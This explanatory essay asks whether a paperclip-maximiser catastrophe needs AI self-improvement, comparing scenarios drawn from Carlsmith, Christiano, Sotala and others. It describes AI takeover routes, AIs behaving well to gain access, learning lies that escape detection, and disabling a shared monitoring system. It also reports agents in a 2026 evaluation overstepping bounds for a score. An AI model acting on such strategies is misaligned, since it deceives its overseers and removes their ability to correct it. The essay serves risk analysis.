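AI that has never improved itself could cause serious harm even without dangerous goals, because a person can supply the motive. Salib mentions bioterrorism and chemical warfare as possible uses of such AI, and thinks that AI short of superintelligence could be as dangerous as nuclear war or a pandemic. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that the spread of powerful AI is a major security risk even if the models are not superintelligent.

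These events would be terrible, but they would not amount to a paperclip catastrophe. Ten million deaths is about 0.12% of the world's population. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt. Evidence that AI could cause a severe pandemic doesn't explain that.

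A paperclip AI would also have a reason not to use such a weapon too soon. If it killed everyone, nobody would mine iron, run the power stations or repair its computers. An AI whose factory made a billion clips a year and could run for another fifty years would lose nearly 50 billion clips, because it could make only a few more before the electricity failed. Killing people would serve its goal only once machines could do their work, and skill in biology would not give it mines and power stations that run themselves.

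Carlsmith's argument requires more than one dangerous skill but less than superintelligence. The AI must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Someone could use an expert hacking program without these last two abilities as a weapon, but only a program that had both could decide for itself that hacking a steel company would get it more paperclips.

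### A capable AI that can be copied

Now suppose the AI starts out as good as a very skilled professional in most fields and never improves, but can run as many copies of itself as the available computers can support.

This version is more plausible than the original in one respect. The AI never rewrites itself, so it cannot lose its goal by doing so, and premise 6 is no longer a problem. Its copies also would not compete with one another if the goal counts every paperclip in the universe.

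Having many copies of an AI might also make up for the lack of superintelligence and replace premise 3. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a million copies would do as much mental work as ten million people. Carlsmith adds that copies might share information and coordinate much better than human groups.

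Extra thinking does not speed up everything. Suppose a steelworks takes a year to plan and three years to build. Copies working at 100 times human speed could finish the plan in under four days, but construction would still take three years, and in that time people could see the site and ask who owned it. Amodei also expects the response time of the physical world to limit such systems.

Copies share weaknesses as well as skills. A million copies of KataGo would all lose to the same ring attack, and a million copies of a paperclip AI might all fall for the same deception. The copies would also need computers that belong to other people. Carlsmith points out that an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations, especially if those organisations have trustworthy AI of their own.

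The catastrophe therefore depends mostly on premise 5, the AI's lead over everyone who could stop it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions that an AI could get this lead without an intelligence explosion if highly destructive ideas are available to minds only slightly better than ours. That is possible, but nobody can say what those ideas are, and the AI would still need to keep its mines and power stations running after using them.

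The AI might not have to escape from its owners first. Sotala lists reasons people might release one voluntarily. They might want its profits or fear falling behind a competitor, intend to commit a crime, believe that it deserves freedom, trust it too much, or be close to death and hope it could save them. An AI could also gain control without being released. If an AI adviser had never been wrong, a company's managers might not risk their jobs by overruling it, even though they would officially still be in charge.

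One commenter in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a LessWrong discussion, expects an AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a more powerful AI that shares its values. If so, the fear of its own successor that Salib describes would not protect people, and might even encourage the AI to act with the abilities it already had. But this is a guess, because no one has measured how difficult either task is. A paperclip catastrophe remains possible without self-improvement, though it is less likely than in the original story, which assumes a superintelligence that already has a lead.

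### When companies do the improving

An AI can also become superintelligent without doing any of the work of improving itself. Companies might keep improving it as they would any other product, until they had built something they could not control. This version is the closest to AI development in 2026, when models wrote much of the code but people still chose the goals.

The article *Without specific countermeasures*, on how such a process could end in an AI takeover, assumes that companies would not need a new training strategy. They would train larger models on more and harder tasks until the models could advance science and technology by themselves. This would satisfy premise 3, very high ability, and probably premise 4 too, because customers pay for skill at planning, persuasion and engineering.

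This version also changes what premise 6 requires. A self-improving paperclip AI has to preserve its goal through every rewrite. If people do the improving, the goals of earlier models do not matter, and a dangerous goal only has to appear in a model powerful enough to act on it. But each new round of training gives people another chance to find and correct a bad goal.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people might deploy a system they don't fully trust. Suppose scientists breed chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, rewarding them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their users and make a billion dollars. They don't care about helping people, and would take power if it got them more food. Some people would use them anyway, especially during a pandemic or a war, and those who refused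 would fall behind. Each new use would give the chimpanzees more opportunities to take power.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives two accounts of how people could then lose control. In the first, the problem starts because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety. An AI told to reduce the number of reported crimes might prevent some crimes, but it might also discourage people from reporting them. People would notice and choose a better measure, and the AI would find ways around that one too. Eventually, correcting the measures would become too complicated for people, so they would automate that as well, using another easily measured goal.

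People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They would grow richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction. Many systems pursuing profit, approval and other measured goals would together disempower people, even if none of those goals resembled making paperclips.

Christiano's other account is closer to Bostrom's. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain it. It would provide useful services for years. A paperclip AI might run an excellent steel company, for example, because that would get it steel without conflict. Its incentives would change once people depended on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed together. A war or a natural disaster might then set off a chain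 of failures that left people permanently without control.

Neither account needs an AI to improve itself. Christiano thinks faster progress would make both problems worse, and that very fast progress would make events look more like the traditional story, with the failure inside one laboratory. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that one could remove almost any single factor he discussed and some risk would remain. That is a reason not to treat self-improvement as essential, but it is not evidence of how large the remaining risk would be.

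Sienicki and Sienicki show how to include the gradual path when adding up the risk:

*P*(existential outcome) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a sudden or spreading disaster on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent losses if a catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 95%. The first term is then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If the chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe is 2%, the total is 2.5%, and most of the risk comes from the gradual path. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so these numbers are only an illustration.

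They also warn against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as disempowerment. Passengers let an autopilot fly the plane, but airlines and governments can still change the rules or replace the system. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way to take such decisions back. Christiano describes how that might happen, but more automation alone is not evidence that it will.

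### Slow self-improvement among rivals

Finally, suppose the AI does improve itself, but slowly, while other AIs of similar strength do the same. How slowly depends partly on whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. The AI may eventually become very capable, but premise 5 is now much harder to satisfy.

A given head start is a smaller advantage when progress is slow. If ability grows by 10% a year, an AI six months ahead of its rivals is about 5% more capable. If ability grows tenfold a year, the same six months make it more than three times as capable. Rivals that were only 5% behind could resist the paperclip AI, and would have reason to, because it would try to take their steel and computers as well as everyone else's.

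Rivalry between AIs would not necessarily protect people, though. Carlsmith observes that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it. If almost all of the most capable AIs were seeking power for themselves, and they controlled most economic and scientific growth, people could lose control to them as a group even though no AI had a lead over the others. The world would then contain some paperclips alongside whatever the other AIs wanted, which differs from Bostrom's ending but might be no better for people.

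Competition can also make an AI act before it is ready. Suppose a paperclip AI has a 10% chance of taking over the world if it tries now, and would have a 40% chance if it prepared for another year. But if it waits, there is an 80% chance that a rival will act first and leave it with nothing. Waiting gives it only an 8% chance (20% × 40%), so it tries now, even though it will probably fail.

Sotala calls a world in which many AIs reason like this "the wars of the desperate AIs". Several weak systems attack because each expects a stronger one to appear, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Slower progress may therefore make a complete takeover less likely but failed attempts more common. These attempts could kill millions of people, but they would also alert the survivors.

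Gradual progress can also lead to the rapid self-improvement in the original scenario. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that an AI that had slowly gained a great deal of economic power might later find a way to become far more powerful. Unlike a factory controller, it would already have money, factories and people who depended on it when its rapid self-improvement began.

| Premise | Improves only at making clips | Fixed ability, many copies | Companies improve it | Improves slowly, among rivals |
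|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General capability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. No safe stopping point | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as with profit | Yes |
| 3. Very high ability | Only at making clips | Numbers may compensate | Yes, through ordinary development | Eventually |
| 4. Gains reach other skills | No | Not needed | Probably | Depends on what it improves |
| 5. A lead over everyone who could stop it | No | Uncertain | People may hand over control | Unlikely alone, possible jointly |
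| 6. Goal survives rewriting | Yes, but it makes no difference | Yes, there is no rewriting | Matters only in the final model | Uncertain |
| 7. Nothing in the goal protects people | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| **What happens to the catastrophe** | **It does not follow** | **Possible but less likely** | **Changes form, often to gradual disempowerment** | **Less likely from one AI; may change to joint control or failed attacks** |

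*Which premises hold in each version of the scenario*

### More time to notice and correct

The main argument for optimism is that slower progress gives people a chance to learn from small failures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this argument to the paperclip scenario. In its example, a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the clips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory or a steel industry.

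The argument is convincing when the AI misunderstands what people want, but weaker when the AI understands perfectly and behaves well to get more access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. AI can help people detect it, and people can examine the inside of a suspect system and add further safeguards around it. These are real advantages, but they depend on people being able to interpret what they find inside the system.

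Small failures do happen early. In July 2026, AI agents in an evaluation overstepped their bounds in pursuit of a score, without any self-improvement. Carlsmith calls early misbehaviour like this a "warning shot", and thinks it could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

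But a warning does not guarantee a solution. If a company trains an AI by penalising detected lies, the AI may learn to tell only lies that escape detection. More capable AIs will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the problem in the 1980s, yet emissions have remained a problem since.

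Extra time helps only if people can respond within it. Suppose AI companies release a model with important new abilities every four months, but testing each model and putting suitable safeguards in place takes a year. Two more models will arrive before the safeguards for the first are ready, even though no model has improved itself. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a slow response isn't always dangerous, since existing restrictions may already cover the new abilities, or companies may delay a release.

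Without an intelligence explosion, the scenario also needs more explanation. A superintelligence can supply whatever plan or technology the story needs, but an AI of roughly human ability has to obtain chips, money and factories by methods people already know about and may be able to block. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds few step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to threatening humanity. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

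Narayanan and Kapoor call the paperclip catastrophe a "speculative" risk because of these gaps. They mean that its true probability might be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. AI is harder to measure than an asteroid because its development depends partly on what companies and governments decide to do. Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, estimated in 2021 that the kind of existential catastrophe he describes had about a 5% chance of happening by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He calls it subjective and highly unstable.

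Having several safeguards protects people less if the safeguards tend to fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki list evaluation, containment, governance and intervention among the barriers that would have to fail. If each of the four independently stopped 80% of dangerous attempts, only 0.16% would get past them all. But they might all rely on the same monitoring system. If an AI could disable that system in 5% of attempts, and the safeguards were useless without it, at least 5% would get through, about thirty times as many.
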